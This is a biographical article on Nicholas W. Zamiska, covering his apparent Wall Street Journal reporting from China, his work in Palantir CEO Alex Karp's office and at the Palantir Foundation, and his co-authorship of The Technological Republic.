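# Nicholas W. Zamiska: from Wall Street Journal reporter to Palantir executive and co-author of The Technological Republic

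## Zamiska's career in outline

Nicholas W. Zamiska is head of corporate affairs at Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Corporate affairs covers a company's dealings with the public, the press and policymakers. He is also legal counsel to the office of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Zamiska has two degrees from Yale University, one of them in law. He and Karp wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025), a bestseller about what the software industry owes the state. He is very probably also the Nicholas Zamiska who reported from Asia for the *Wall Street Journal* in the 2000s, although his official biographies don't mention such a job.

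Zamiska attracts more notice outside his trade than most heads of corporate affairs because Karp has far more to say in public than most chief executives, on subjects such as conscription, immigration and the superiority of the West, and because the two wrote a book together. Karp still tends to get the credit for it. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X, which drew 32 million views within days. Fortune (2026) introduced the post as based on a book by the company's CEO and named Zamiska only afterwards. In a hostile commentary, *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (Karpf, 2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf named both men and then wrote of "Karp's book". Outsiders cannot tell from the joint byline who drafted what. Since Zamiska works for Karp, he may be setting down Karp's views or supplying some of them.

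### Palantir and its chief executive

Palantir's software connects an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. Government agencies, the military and major corporations use it, according to Rogin and Corkery's report for the American broadcaster PBS. Karp founded the company in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel, Joe Lonsdale, Stephen Cohen and Nathan Gettings. It grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a wish to improve American security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The CIA was an early investor and became a major client, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement began working with Palantir under President Obama. Palantir's products also helped Ukraine in the early months of Russia's full-scale invasion. Nearly $2 billion of the company's $4.48 billion revenue in 2025 came from the US government, much of it from the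 Department of Defense, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*.

The central argument of The Technological Republic is that the software industry should rebuild its relationship with government, and about two fifths of Palantir's revenue comes from a single government. Both authors therefore have a stake in the argument, though it may still be right. Palantir's contracts with that government also keep it in political trouble. Critics accuse the company of powering mass surveillance, which it denies, and Yildirim reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in 2027, are preparing to investigate its government work. In November 2026 news came that Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, had joined the company as an adviser. Corporate affairs includes relations with policymakers, so the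 investigations will probably take up much of Zamiska's time.

Karp came to software from law and philosophy. He earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Haverford College in 1989 and a law degree at Stanford in 1992, where he met Thiel. He then moved to Germany for a doctorate in social theory, which he finished at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2002. His thesis on aggression extended a concept from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons by describing how jargon, aggression and culture are connected. Karp wrote it in German, although he had permission to write in English. His biographer, Michael Steinberger, notes that he had no technical or business training before Palantir. Zamiska also trained in law, so the book's argument about what engineers should build comes from two law graduates.

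### A timeline with gaps

For Karp, then, almost every step has a year. For Zamiska the years begin late, and several steps have none at all.

| Date | Step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No published year | Birth in New York City | Stated in an official biography |
| No published year | Degree from Yale College | Stated; subject not given |
| 2007 | Reporting from Asia for the *Wall Street Journal*, including an investigation of brain surgery in China | Link to the Palantir executive inferred |
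| No published year | J.D. from Yale Law School | Stated; place in the sequence inferred |
| Perhaps about 2015 | Start of the long conversation with Karp | Inferred from the book's preface |
| By 2024 | Both current titles at Palantir | Stated |
| February 2025 | US publication of *The Technological Republic* | Stated |
| April 2026 | Still head of corporate affairs | Stated |

Zamiska's birthplace comes from the author note in the 2026 British paperback of Karp and Zamiska's *The Technological Republic*. The note is the fullest official account of his life, and its four sentences cover his two titles, his seat on the board of the Palantir Foundation (a non-profit concerned with defence policy), his birthplace and his education. Yale College is Yale's undergraduate school. The J.D., or Juris Doctor, is the standard American law degree and normally takes three years of full-time study.

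Other biographies add very little. Penguin Random House's *Nicholas W. Zamiska*, the American publisher's author page, lists his titles and the two Yale schools. AbeBooks' *Nicholas W. Zamiska* also includes the foundation. DLD's *Nicholas Zamiska*, from a conference in Munich in September 2025, omits Yale but lists him as head of the foundation's operations. The oldest is TIME's *Alexander C. Karp and Nicholas W. Zamiska*, an author note from 2024, a year before the book was published.

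All five biographies describe his job in nearly the same words. The photograph on the publisher's page came from Palantir, and the text probably did too, or at least everyone copied from one original. If so, the five biographies amount to one piece of evidence about Zamiska's career. None gives a year for either degree or mentions a law-school clinic, a student newspaper or journal, a clerkship, a law firm or any other employer before Palantir. These omissions may not mean much, since author notes are short and Karp's own note in the paperback has no degree years either. Karp's dates are easy to find elsewhere because journalists have written about him at length, but Zamiska has had no comparable attention.

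The most important missing detail is when he joined Palantir, because it affects how much of Karp's public writing he could have contributed to. The paperback offers two clues. In the preface, dated November 2024, Karp and Zamiska call the book the product of a "nearly decade-long conversation" between them, which would have begun in about 2015. On the cover, the publisher calls Zamiska Karp's "long-time deputy".

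Neither phrase shows when Zamiska was hired. He and Karp could have begun their discussions about the West before or after he joined Palantir, so he may have joined before 2015 or after it. "Nearly decade-long" is also a round figure and may be imprecise. Still, the two phrases make it likely that the two men had worked together for several years when the book appeared, and that Karp did not bring in a writer just for the book.

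The earlier years are even harder to reconstruct. If the *Journal* reporter is the same man, he was working in Asia in 2007. If he left soon afterwards and entered law school in the autumn of 2008, he would have graduated in 2011 at the earliest, about four years before the conversation with Karp seems to have begun. He could have spent those years practising law, in more journalism, or already at Palantir. He could also have started law school later, which would shorten or eliminate the gap. All this assumes that the law degree came after the reporting, which is the natural order for a career that ends in a legal post, but no official biography mentions both.

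### The present job

The record is firmer from 2024 onwards. TIME gave both titles that year, and the 2026 paperback has them unchanged. In April 2026 Fortune and Karpf independently called Zamiska Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Neither added the legal title, but journalists often shorten double titles, and there is no sign that he has given up the legal role.

Zamiska is counsel to the office of the chief executive, a title that is easy to mistake for Palantir's top legal job. Palantir's *Executive Management* lists Ryan Taylor as both chief legal officer and chief revenue officer. Zamiska's role is narrower and depends on a single person. His title alone does not show what he does from day to day. Someone in that post might review contracts, advise the chief executive on what is safe to say in public, or do very little legal work.

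The publisher's word "deputy" needs the same caution. It fits Zamiska as Karp's close aide and co-author, but it is poor evidence that he is second in command of Palantir. The company has a president, Stephen Cohen, who is one of its founders, as well as a chief technology officer and a chief financial officer. *In Print*, a notice of the book from Stanford Law School, which Karp attended, uses the vaguer term "Palantir executive".

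### Whether the reporter and the executive are one man

The *Journal* years are the most interesting part of Zamiska's early career and the least well established. No official biography includes them, and neither do the 2026 articles in which he appears as Karp's co-author. His identification as the *Journal* reporter rests on the shared name and on dates that fit.

The shared name is good evidence that the reporter and the executive are the same person, because Zamiska is a rare surname and the first names also match, though coincidence is possible. The dates are weaker evidence. A reporter active in 2007 had time to take a law degree and be in conversation with Karp by about 2015, but so did many other people. Companies often hire reporters for work like running corporate affairs and writing books with the chief executive, so the executive's job also fits a former journalist. This is weak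 evidence, however, because the job would suit many people who never worked for a newspaper.

The only evidence against the identification is that the biographies don't mention the *Wall Street Journal*. The omission is a little odd, since years as a foreign correspondent for a leading newspaper would do a political author no harm. The paperback even prints praise from the *Journal* in its opening pages without saying that one of its authors may once have worked there. But the biographies also leave out everything else Zamiska did before Palantir, apart from his education. The reporter and the Palantir executive are very probably the same person, though this remains an inference until a source such as an interview or a Yale alumni notice mentions both jobs together.

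## Reporting from Asia for the Wall Street Journal

Zamiska's byline appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* from at least March 2006 to at least February 2008. Most of his known stories from this period are about health, and most are set in China. He wrote about bird flu, village doctors, contaminated ginger and brain surgery on mentally ill people. The brain-surgery investigation drew the most comment from doctors, which makes its findings and effects easier to judge. If the reporter is the Palantir executive, as he very probably is, it is also one of the few substantial pieces he published under his name alone.

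### The operation on Mi Zhantao

The investigation ran on the front page on 2 November 2007. It opened with Mi Zhantao, a poor 25-year-old who lived with his parents outside a provincial capital in eastern China. Mi was depressed and had trouble socialising, and doctors told him he had schizophrenia and recommended brain surgery. His family paid about $4,800 for it at No. 454 Hospital of the People's Liberation Army in Nanjing. That was four years' income and more than their life savings. The surgeon, Wang Yifang, operated on Mi the day they met. The medical blog KevinMD reprinted this opening in *Brain surgery for schizophrenia*. The operation went badly for Mi, who had neurological problems afterwards, according to the 2008 Psychiatric Times essay *Psychosurgery-Old and New*.

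Doctors call this surgery ablative because it deliberately destroys tissue. Wang drilled tiny holes in Mi's skull, pushed in a needle seven and a half inches long and burned small areas that he thought were causing the symptoms. The method is much more precise than the lobotomies of the 1940s and 1950s, in which the American physician Walter Freeman drove an ice pick in above the eye without seeing what he was cutting. Modern surgeons use brain scans to guide the instrument to a chosen point. In the United States they mostly aim at the anterior cingulate gyrus, a region involved in emotion. Chinese surgeons believed that several small burns in different places worked better, according to Psychiatric Times. The damage is permanent in either case. With deep brain stimulation, a newer treatment that uses implanted electrodes, doctors can adjust the current or switch it off.

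Surgeons still perform ablative surgery for mental illness on a small scale, for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder that nothing else has helped, according to *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues, 2021). A follow-up study at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston found significant improvement in about a third of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But schizophrenia, the diagnosis of most of Wang's patients, is not an accepted reason for the modern operation.

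Wang told Zamiska that he had performed nearly 1,000 of these operations since the hospital began offering them in 2004, or roughly one every working day. Massachusetts General, one of the leading centres in the field, said it had performed a little over 800 cingulotomies (the usual American version of the operation) since 1962, or about 18 a year. Michael Schulder, president of the American Society for Stereotactic and Functional Neurosurgery, told the *Journal*, "If he had done 10, it would be highly controversial."

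Zamiska attributed the use of brain surgery for mental illness in China to financial incentives. Chinese doctors could earn as much as 90% of their income from bonuses tied to the business they brought in, according to Henk Bekedam, who had recently left his post as the World Health Organization's chief representative in China. Hospitals advertised the surgery in glossy brochures, and families with access to few psychiatric services spent their savings on it. Relatives described minimal tests beforehand and almost no follow-up, and it was doubtful whether patients had given informed consent. These details come from a summary of the story, BioEdge's *Chinese neurosurgeons cash in on mental illness*.

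Wang argued in his defence that medicine could not help 30% to 50% of the patients in many Chinese mental hospitals, and that these patients were a great burden to their families and society. He may have been right about the need, but it is hard to see how a surgeon who met Mi on the day of the operation could have been sure that medicine couldn't help Mi.

### Massachusetts General as the standard

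An essay in Psychiatric Times called the investigation "carefully documented" and endorsed its main finding, that surgery in China had become a business. The essay's writer had also corresponded with Yang Shao, who reported that makers of the surgical equipment were pressing for more operations in China and elsewhere. The essay offers no independent check of Mi's case.

Zamiska had contrasted the Chinese hospitals with American programmes such as the one at Massachusetts General, where psychiatrists, neurologists and neurosurgeons screen each candidate together and operate on few. The essay accepted the contrast but did not consider the Boston programme a sound model for other countries, mainly because nobody from outside the hospital reviewed its decisions. Colleagues in one institution feel pressure to agree, even when they come from different departments. A 1991 United Nations resolution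 calls for an independent external body to check both the patient's consent and the need for surgery.

It was also doubtful whether someone with intractable obsessive-compulsive disorder could give informed consent. Referring doctors had to attest that drugs and therapy had failed, but the hospital could not easily tell whether the patient had kept to the treatment. It also accepted patients from the age of 18, when the brain is still developing.

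Years earlier, the physician who made this criticism had chaired a committee drafting rules on psychosurgery for the state of Massachusetts and proposed mandatory outside review, which a neurologist from Massachusetts General was among those to reject. That might be a reason to discount the criticism a little, but evidence from China supports it. *Neurosurgical treatment for addiction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier boom there in ablative surgery for drug addicts. Every hospital involved had the approval of its own ethics committee, but in some hospitals the committee was only a formality. An in-house panel is therefore a weak safeguard where the hospital profits from the operation. Zamiska's reporting on Nanjing still stands, since even an imperfect screening process is far better than none, but copying Boston's process would not have been enough.

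### Did the story change Chinese policy?

On 5 February 2008 Zamiska reported that China planned to regulate the surgery. Senior officials who met in January to evaluate the procedure supported it but agreed that it needed a set of standards, according to United Press International's *China takes closer look at brain surgery* (2008), which summarised the article. The main source was Wang, who had an interest in saying that the government was on his side. An official of the China Medical Association confirmed that there had recently been a meeting on surgery for mental illness but would not say more.

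It is not clear that the first story produced the plans. Psychiatric Times makes the link look stronger than it is by saying that the second report came "within weeks" of the first, when the gap was 95 days. It also gives better evidence of a quick reaction. Citing a personal communication from Yang Shao and Bin Xie dated December 2007, it says that the proposed Chinese standards resembled those at Massachusetts General, the hospital Zamiska had held up as a contrast. Proposals of some kind therefore seem to have existed within two months of the investigation, before the January meeting.

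Both facts have other possible explanations, however. Proposals that existed by December could have been in preparation before November, and anyone drafting rules for this surgery would probably look at Massachusetts General even without the article. The health ministry had also dealt with a similar case. In November 2004 it stopped hospitals from selling ablative surgery as a treatment for drug addiction, after at least several hundred operations and a public controversy in which Chinese journalists played a large part. Ma and colleagues describe hospitals selling a poorly tested operation for profit, much the same pattern that Zamiska found three years later. Officials who had dealt with that scandal could have foreseen similar problems with surgery for schizophrenia without reading about them in an American newspaper.

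The investigation may well have made the officials act sooner, since a front-page story in a leading foreign newspaper is embarrassing. But no official has said so on the record, and the case that it caused them to act is weak.

The rules that followed were broader than the January discussions. From 1 May 2009, a new scheme for medical technologies put surgery for mental disorders in Category 3, along with gene therapy, sex-change operations and stem-cell injections. According to the British charity Progress Educational Trust, the ministry took direct responsibility for monitoring everything in that category. The scheme covered so many unrelated treatments that it is very unlikely to have been a response to one article about one operation, though the article could have affected which category the operation was put in.

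In 2015 the ministry's successor, the National Health and Family Planning Commission (2015), removed part of that control by abolishing the requirement that hospitals obtain approval before using Category 3 technologies. The change was part of a wider government drive to cut administrative approvals. The commission kept a ban on techniques with serious safety or ethical problems and issued a list of others that hospitals could use only under restrictions.

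### Bird flu, village doctors and ginger

Zamiska's reporting on bird flu is more likely to have changed something. On 13 March 2006 he reported that the World Health Organization (WHO), which was urging China and other countries to share their data on the H5N1 virus, was running a database of the virus's genetic sequences that only selected scientists could use. It held some 2,300 sequences, about a third of all those known. H5N1 had killed about 100 people, and scientists feared it might start a pandemic. The blog Daily Kos reprinted the opening of the story. The story centred on Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary scientist whose laboratory had received the first sample from Africa. Capua turned down an offer of access to the closed database in return for the sample's sequence, and put the sequence in a public archive instead.

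*Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett, 2017) explains the secrecy in a history of the affair. Several affected countries did not want their data released without permission, so the managers of an American database at Los Alamos created a password-protected section. If they had opened it to everyone, some governments might have stopped contributing.

About a week after the first story, Zamiska reported that the WHO was seriously discussing wider access and planned to ask its member states to pledge to share virus data. Effect Measure's *No more business as usual for flu data* (2006), a post on a public-health blog, gave him some of the credit. It also credited Capua, editorials in *Nature* and the *New York Times*, and three other journalists, one of whom had raised a similar problem at an American government agency six months earlier.

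The coverage also led the office of the UN Secretary-General to ask Peter Bogner, a studio executive with wide contacts in the media, to look into the claims that the WHO had a secret database. By 17 March, four days after Zamiska's story, Bogner was corresponding about it with Margaret Chan, who later became the WHO's director-general. Bogner later set up and largely paid for GISAID, a database for sharing flu data that opened in 2008. Its users have to identify themselves and credit the laboratories whose data they use, which made governments more willing to contribute. By 2016 it had more than 6,500 users and the most complete collection of flu sequences in the world.

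Other reporters also covered the subject, so saying that Zamiska's story led to GISAID would be an overstatement. Still, the timing fits closely, and there is a documented request that arose from press coverage, unlike in the case of the brain surgery. Zamiska also reported on Bogner's role in a story of 30 August 2006 about a non-scientist pushing for shared data. Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett use both that article and the one about Capua as sources for their history.

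*In China, Farmers Become Health-Care Monitors* (Zamiska, 2007), a front-page story of 13 February, described an experiment in the mountain village of Xinlian. Most village doctors in China earned their entire income from the drugs they sold, which gave them an incentive to overprescribe. William Hsiao, an economist at Harvard, had designed an insurance plan that paid doctors a salary of about $30 a month and let villagers elect a council to monitor the doctors. In March 2004 the council fined one doctor 100 yuan, about $13, for overprescribing. In July, after reviewing 187 of his prescriptions, it expelled him from the plan.

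The council had no power to take away the doctor's licence, and some villagers kept going to him. That autumn an eight-year-old boy died after the doctor treated him for flu. Zamiska printed accounts from two officials. A township official told him that a government investigation had partly blamed overprescription, while a county official said that nobody had established the cause because the family buried the boy before an autopsy. The brain-surgery investigation nine months later also dealt with doctors whose income depended on how much treatment they sold, but on a larger scale.

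His other confirmed story of that autumn, written with David Kesmodel, came out on 19 November, 17 days after the one about Mi. The Wall Street Journal's *Tainted Ginger's Long Trip From China to U.S. Stores* (2007) followed a shipment of ginger containing a dangerous pesticide that had reached two dozen Californian supermarkets in July. The ginger had travelled some 8,000 miles through so many middlemen that it was hard to say who had supplied it, let alone which farm had grown it. Christopher Ranch, the Californian distributor, had not tested it because it expected the Chinese exporter to follow American rules. The owner said he had begun testing since the recall, but the government should do more of the work. The company also stopped buying ginger from China and turned to Brazil and Hawaii, according to The Produce News' *Distributor and retailer drop China-sourced fresh ginger*.

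It is uncertain where Zamiska lived during these years. The datelines on his stories show only where the reporting took place, and the ginger story, from Juxian in China, had two authors, so he may not have reported from there himself. The article on Xinlian credits a contributor, Zhou Yang, "in Beijing", which may mean that Zamiska worked from another city, but newspapers also credit colleagues in the reporter's own bureau. His latest confirmed story, on the planned rules for brain surgery, appeared on 5 February 2008, early enough for him to start law school that autumn.

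## Working in the office of Palantir's chief executive

Zamiska wrote under his own byline at the *Wall Street Journal*, but much of what he has worked on at Palantir has been published under Karp's name.

### What the titles cover

The jobs other people hold at Palantir help narrow down what Zamiska's titles cover. The company has a separate head of communications, Lisa Gordon, according to the Fortune article *How Palantir’s CEO forged a connection with investors* (Mathews, 2025). By February 2025 it had also hired a head of global policy, Machalagh Carr, who had been chief of staff to the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, according to *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that follows technology companies. Gordon and Carr may both answer to Zamiska, or his title may cover less than it would elsewhere. The congressional investigations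 that Democrats are preparing could therefore take up more of Carr's time than of his.

The division of legal work is a little clearer, since Ryan Taylor is the chief legal officer and Zamiska's legal post covers only Karp's office. Taylor also speaks to investors as chief revenue officer, and he told them on the August 2026 earnings call that customers were "choosing AI sovereignty over dependency", as Fortune (2026) reported.

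Karp's office includes at least one lawyer besides Zamiska. The Federalist Society's *Zachary Austin*, a short biography, gives Austin's title as "Counsel, Office of the CEO" and says that he advises Karp. Austin previously worked on Supreme Court briefs at Jones Day and clerked for two federal appeals judges. The Org's *Palantir*, an undated organisation chart, lists Zamiska among five people in the office, not counting Karp's executive assistant and two chiefs of staff. Karp evidently has several people he can call on, but he relies on Zamiska for one regular task.

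### The shareholder letters

Palantir publishes its shareholder letters in English, French and German with its quarterly results. They run from a few hundred words to about 1,500. Karp told Mathews that he had thought earnings calls were "BS", and he describes the letters as a way to explain the company directly to people who may have invested their own money in it. Amit Kukreja, an investor with a popular YouTube channel, reads each letter aloud on a livestream.

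By October 2025 Mathews had counted 14 quarterly letters in three years. Palantir's *Events*, the company's list of investor events, also lists 14 from May 2022 to August 2025, and three more by May 2026. Another came out in August 2026, for a total of at least 18.

Karp signs the letters alone but writes them with Zamiska, according to Mathews, who doesn't say which of them drafts or when the arrangement began. Her most useful evidence is an email from Gordon, who reads each letter before it is published but "never" edits it. "Only Nick and he discuss the letter," Gordon wrote, adding that the letters go out as Karp wishes. Zamiska therefore does more than take dictation, though the email doesn't show which ideas are his.

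Gordon's account calls for a little caution, since a head of communications has good reason to present the letters as Karp's unfiltered voice, which is much of their appeal. The letters are also formal communications with the market. In a filing to the US financial regulator, Palantir (2026) announced the letter of 2 February 2026 under Regulation FD, a rule meant to stop companies from giving important information to some investors before others. Somebody else at the company probably checks the figures in them. It must also help that Zamiska, one of the two writers, is a lawyer, but it is unknown whether he reviews the letters in that capacity.

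Palantir's *Annual Letter* (2022) is an early example of how Karp gets from software to politics. It is dated 14 February 2022, three days before the company reported its annual results and three months before the first quarterly letter. It has six short numbered parts and no revenue figures, but Karp still begins with the business. Palantir started with "about five people and an idea for a product", he writes, and every large organisation is now turning into a software company whether it wants to or not. He argues that building software for such organisations takes years and some protection from the market, which tends to ask for things it doesn't need.

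Karp then criticizes the big consumer internet companies, arguing that they make their money by extracting people's personal information. He calls the value of their software "essentially parasitic". Palantir has declined to make money from data it doesn't own. Its customers pay for the software itself, so in Karp's view Palantir does well only when its customers do.

Halfway through, Karp turns from customers to country, announcing that Palantir has chosen a side and supports the defence of the United States. He complains that the "governing elite" does not bear the costs of that defence, and that a "technocratic elite" in Silicon Valley may think the world's great moral and political questions are mostly settled. Between these complaints, he credits American culture for the growth of Palantir's sales at home. In the last part, he connects the two subjects: "A fortunate union exists between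 our business and moral objectives."

The argument is weak where it moves from serving customers to serving the public. A supplier can be aligned with a government agency while the agency uses the software on people who have no say in the contract. The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* cites ImmigrationOS, which Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement under a $30 million contract. The system combines records into a profile that identifies the next person for an officer to find, and critics say it does so whether or not the records are accurate. The agency and Palantir may both be satisfied with the system even when a wrong record harms the person profiled. Karp admits in the letter that Palantir's products have taken lives as well as saved them, but he names no military or police use that the company would refuse.

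Zamiska's part in the 2022 letter is unconfirmed, because Mathews was writing more than three years later and mainly about the quarterly series. But the letter's themes continue through that series and into the book.

The quarterly letters accompany Palantir's financial results, and how closely the politics relate to the results varies. Karp published the first letter on 9 May 2022, the day Palantir's shares fell by more than 20%. He described a world "at an inflection point" and warned that people were underestimating the risk of nuclear conflict in Europe, according to Marquardt (2022), in *Peter Thiel’s surveillance firm warns the world ‘significantly underestimates’ the risk*. That warning was at least related to the business, since Palantir sells to Western armies. In August 2025, when quarterly revenue had just passed $1 billion, Karp quoted himself and C. S. Lewis, according to Constellation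 Research's *Palantir's software revolution*.

The November 2025 letter strayed furthest from Palantir's financial results. The company had taken in $1.18 billion in the quarter, and Karp used the letter to call for a return to "a shared national experience". By this he meant a common identity that puts forward certain values and ways of living "at the exclusion of others". Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Thinks the Haters Are ‘Confounded’ By His Success* quoted the passage with some disbelief. Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that the rejection of a common culture "has had significant costs". These remarks seem of little use to shareholders except in deciding whether to trust Karp, and that may be their purpose. Karp told Mathews that people can find out whether they agree with someone when that person lays out the assumptions and debates them.

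Karp's letter of August 2026 again combined politics with financial results. Quarterly revenue had risen 93% in a year to $1.94 billion, and Karp noted that net income for the quarter, about $1.1 billion, was more than Palantir's total revenue a year earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he attributed the success to organisations becoming aware of the risks of depending on the companies that make language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. He also found "Marxist overtones and undertones" in Palantir's business.

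Organisations with that worry are the customers Palantir wants, so the warning is also a sales pitch, though it may still be sound. Palantir also accuses the model makers of taking customers' private data. Fortune noted that the model makers dispute this, and a letter from a competitor is a poor basis for deciding who is right.

Karp mostly writes "we" in the letters, which suggests more agreement inside Palantir than there is. He told Mathews that employees regularly use the company's Slack channels to object to his views, and that nobody has to agree with him about Ukraine, immigration enforcement or Israel. The letters are better evidence of what Karp and Zamiska are willing to publish than of what Palantir's staff believe.

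### The Palantir Foundation

Zamiska is more visible at the Palantir Foundation for Defense Policy and International Affairs, a Washington non-profit. Palantir launched it quietly in 2023, and it received non-profit tax status in March 2024, according to the Tech Transparency Project. The foundation calls itself non-partisan and says it exists to sponsor research, fellowships and conferences on national security. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with US security clearances, reported that the foundation's early plans included a journal of provocative essays, open to outside writers, and grants for students working in software, defence policy or international affairs.

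The foundation held its first Atlantic & Pacific Forum, a conference on AI in warfare co-sponsored by *Foreign Policy* magazine, in May 2024. Speakers included Linda Lourie, a former White House and Pentagon official, and Nina Kollars, who had advised a senior Pentagon official on research and engineering. In July the foundation published the first issue of its journal, *The Republic*.

All this cost little by Palantir's standards. Grantable's *The Palantir Foundation for Defense Policy*, a page on a fundraising site that draws on the foundation's 2024 tax return, lists revenue of $2.5 million and spending of $273,442. The difference equals the foundation's assets of $2,226,558, so the foundation apparently had no money before that year. It recorded no grants in 2024, which suggests that the student grants had not yet started.

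The same return lists four directors, all of them Palantir executives: Karp, who is chairman; Taylor; the chief financial officer, David Glazer; and Zamiska, who is also treasurer and secretary. It lists no pay for any of them and gives Zamiska's time as 0.01 hours. The form's figure is for average hours per week, so this would be about half an hour a year. However, DLD's conference biography of September 2025 says that Zamiska leads the foundation's operations.

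The conflict is probably not serious, although nobody can lead an organisation's operations in half an hour a year. The return lists the same 0.01 hours a week for all four directors, which looks like a token entry. The biography is also later than the year the return covers, and Zamiska may have taken on more in the meantime. He is the only one of the four who holds two offices as well as a directorship, and both offices, treasurer and secretary, involve paperwork. He therefore seems more likely to run the foundation than just to lend it his name. It is unclear how much of the daily work he does himself and how much he leaves to staff.

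The Tech Transparency Project argues that the foundation exists to help Palantir's business. In February 2025 it described the foundation as the softer part of an influence campaign that also included lobbying and hiring former officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. It warned that by paying for conferences, papers and commentary, Palantir could create an "echo chamber effect" around ideas that suit the company. It noted that AI in warfare, the subject of the first forum, is central to what Palantir sells. The first issue of *The Republic* also carried an essay by Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp, who wanted the government and Silicon Valley to "seriously partner" against autocrats. The investigation does not name Zamiska, and Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

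The charge is convincing about whose interests the foundation serves. Four Palantir executives are unlikely to sponsor much work that would hurt Palantir's sales. They probably also believe what the foundation publishes, since Karp was making similar arguments in 2022, before it existed. But because those beliefs also suit Palantir's commercial interests, an outsider can't tell how much each influences what the foundation publishes.

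The case that the foundation actually had influence is much weaker. The Tech Transparency Project identifies no contract or policy that changed because of a forum or an essay, and the sums are small. Palantir spent close to $5.8 million on lobbying in 2024, about 21 times what the foundation spent. Moore (2025) reports in *Palantir Gives Millions to Reagan Library as Its Defense Contracts Skyrocket* that the company has also given more than $5 million since 2023 to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, another non-profit that tries to shape defence policy. If Palantir wants allies in Washington, its foundation was one of its cheaper ways of finding them, at least in 2024. The hiring has continued. Yildirim reported that Jon Tester, the former senator, described his new role as "advisory in nature" and "not lobbying".

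### Speaking without Karp

Zamiska sometimes appears in public in his own right. In September 2025 he spoke at the DLD Future Hub conference in Munich with Ludovic Subran of the insurer Allianz, in a session named after the book. According to the organisers' summary, the session started from the question of whether Silicon Valley had wasted immense talent on "the trivial and ephemeral" while neglecting problems that could decide civilisation's future. DLD lists no other speaker. The talk is evidence that Zamiska can present the book's argument without Karp, though it is not evidence that the two disagree about any of it.

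He faced a more pointed question back at Yale, where the foundation held its third Atlantic and Pacific Forum on a Thursday in April 2026, co-hosted by the university's Jackson School of Global Affairs. Alex Bronzini-Vender, a student, described the event in a *New York Magazine* article that also appears as QOSHE's *Palantir Comes to Campus* (2026). The organisers had not publicised the forum online or put up a sign in the lobby, and they had sent invitations only to selected Yale students. Bronzini-Vender replied to a plain-text digital poster that was circulating and persuaded a passing student to open the door.

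Ted Wittenstein, a former Yale classmate, asked Zamiska where regulation of AI might be warranted. Zamiska named no "red lines" (uses of AI that should be off limits whatever their benefits) and called for a closer partnership between government and private companies.

That reply doesn't really answer the question. A partnership determines who builds AI for the state and on what terms, while regulation limits what anyone, including the state and its partners, may do with it. A country can have either without the other. Zamiska's approach has some merit, because a company working inside an agency may spot a dangerous use long before a regulator hears of it. But the company also has a reason to keep quiet, because the agency is paying it. Closer partnership between government and technology companies would also be good for Palantir's sales.

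It would be unfair to conclude from this answer that Zamiska opposes all regulation of AI. He was answering a question at a conference, and people often avoid committing their employer to limits on the spot. Still, Wittenstein had asked directly where rules might be needed, and a head of corporate affairs who had a limit in mind could have named it. The answer also matches Karp's 2022 letter, in which he called all technology, including Palantir's, dangerous and proposed no rules for it.

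## Writing The Technological Republic with Alex Karp

Zamiska helps write Palantir's shareholder letters, but Karp alone signs them. The two men share the byline on *The Technological Republic* and several pieces published around the same time. In the book, they argue that American software companies have a duty to help defend their country and should build AI for its armed forces. According to the preface, the project grew out of nearly ten years of conversation between them. Parts of the argument appeared in print well before the book.

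### From essays to a bestseller

Karp published the material on weapons first, under his name alone, in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), an essay on the creation of AI weapons that the *New York Times* ran in July 2023. He opened it with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the secret New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer later told a government panel that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

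Karp and Zamiska shifted their subject from weapons to belief in *Silicon Valley Has a Harvard Problem*, an essay published in TIME on 12 February 2024. The essay begins with Frank Collin, an American Nazi who planned a march in the 1970s through Skokie, Illinois, where many residents were Jewish. The American Civil Liberties Union defended Collin's right to march. Its director, Aryeh Neier, had fled Nazi Germany as a child and later estimated that the organisation lost 30,000 members because of the decision. Karp and Zamiska admire Neier for detesting Collin's views, defending his right to express them and accepting the consequences.

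They contrast Neier with the presidents of Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, whose testimony to Congress about antisemitism in December 2023 struck them as calculated and unfeeling. They argue that the same culture produced technology executives so afraid of giving offence that they have stopped forming views. Their main example is an April 2018 letter in which more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to abandon a Pentagon project. Karp and Zamiska write that these employees "know what they oppose but not what they are for".

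The example of the Google employees doesn't fit the argument well. They publicly told their own employer to stay out of "the business of war", so they held a belief and took some risk for it. The employees do better than most executives by the standard Karp and Zamiska apply to Neier.

The investor Marc Andreessen called the essay "worth reading and thinking deeply about" on the day it appeared, according to the recommendations site Upcarta (2024). The head of a professional council for executive communication criticized it in Pro Rhetoric's *The Emperor's New Thought Leadership Platform* (2024), summarizing its 2,488 words as the idea that executives should have more ideas about society. "What kinds of ideas?" he asked. "The authors don't say." Reviewers of the book made the same complaint a year later.

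The book reuses much of the essay. A line from Goethe's *Faust* about touching the hearts of others became an epigraph, and so did the philosopher Michael Sandel's remark about where "liberals fear to tread". The title of the book's second part, "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind", echoes Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind*, which the essay quotes at length.

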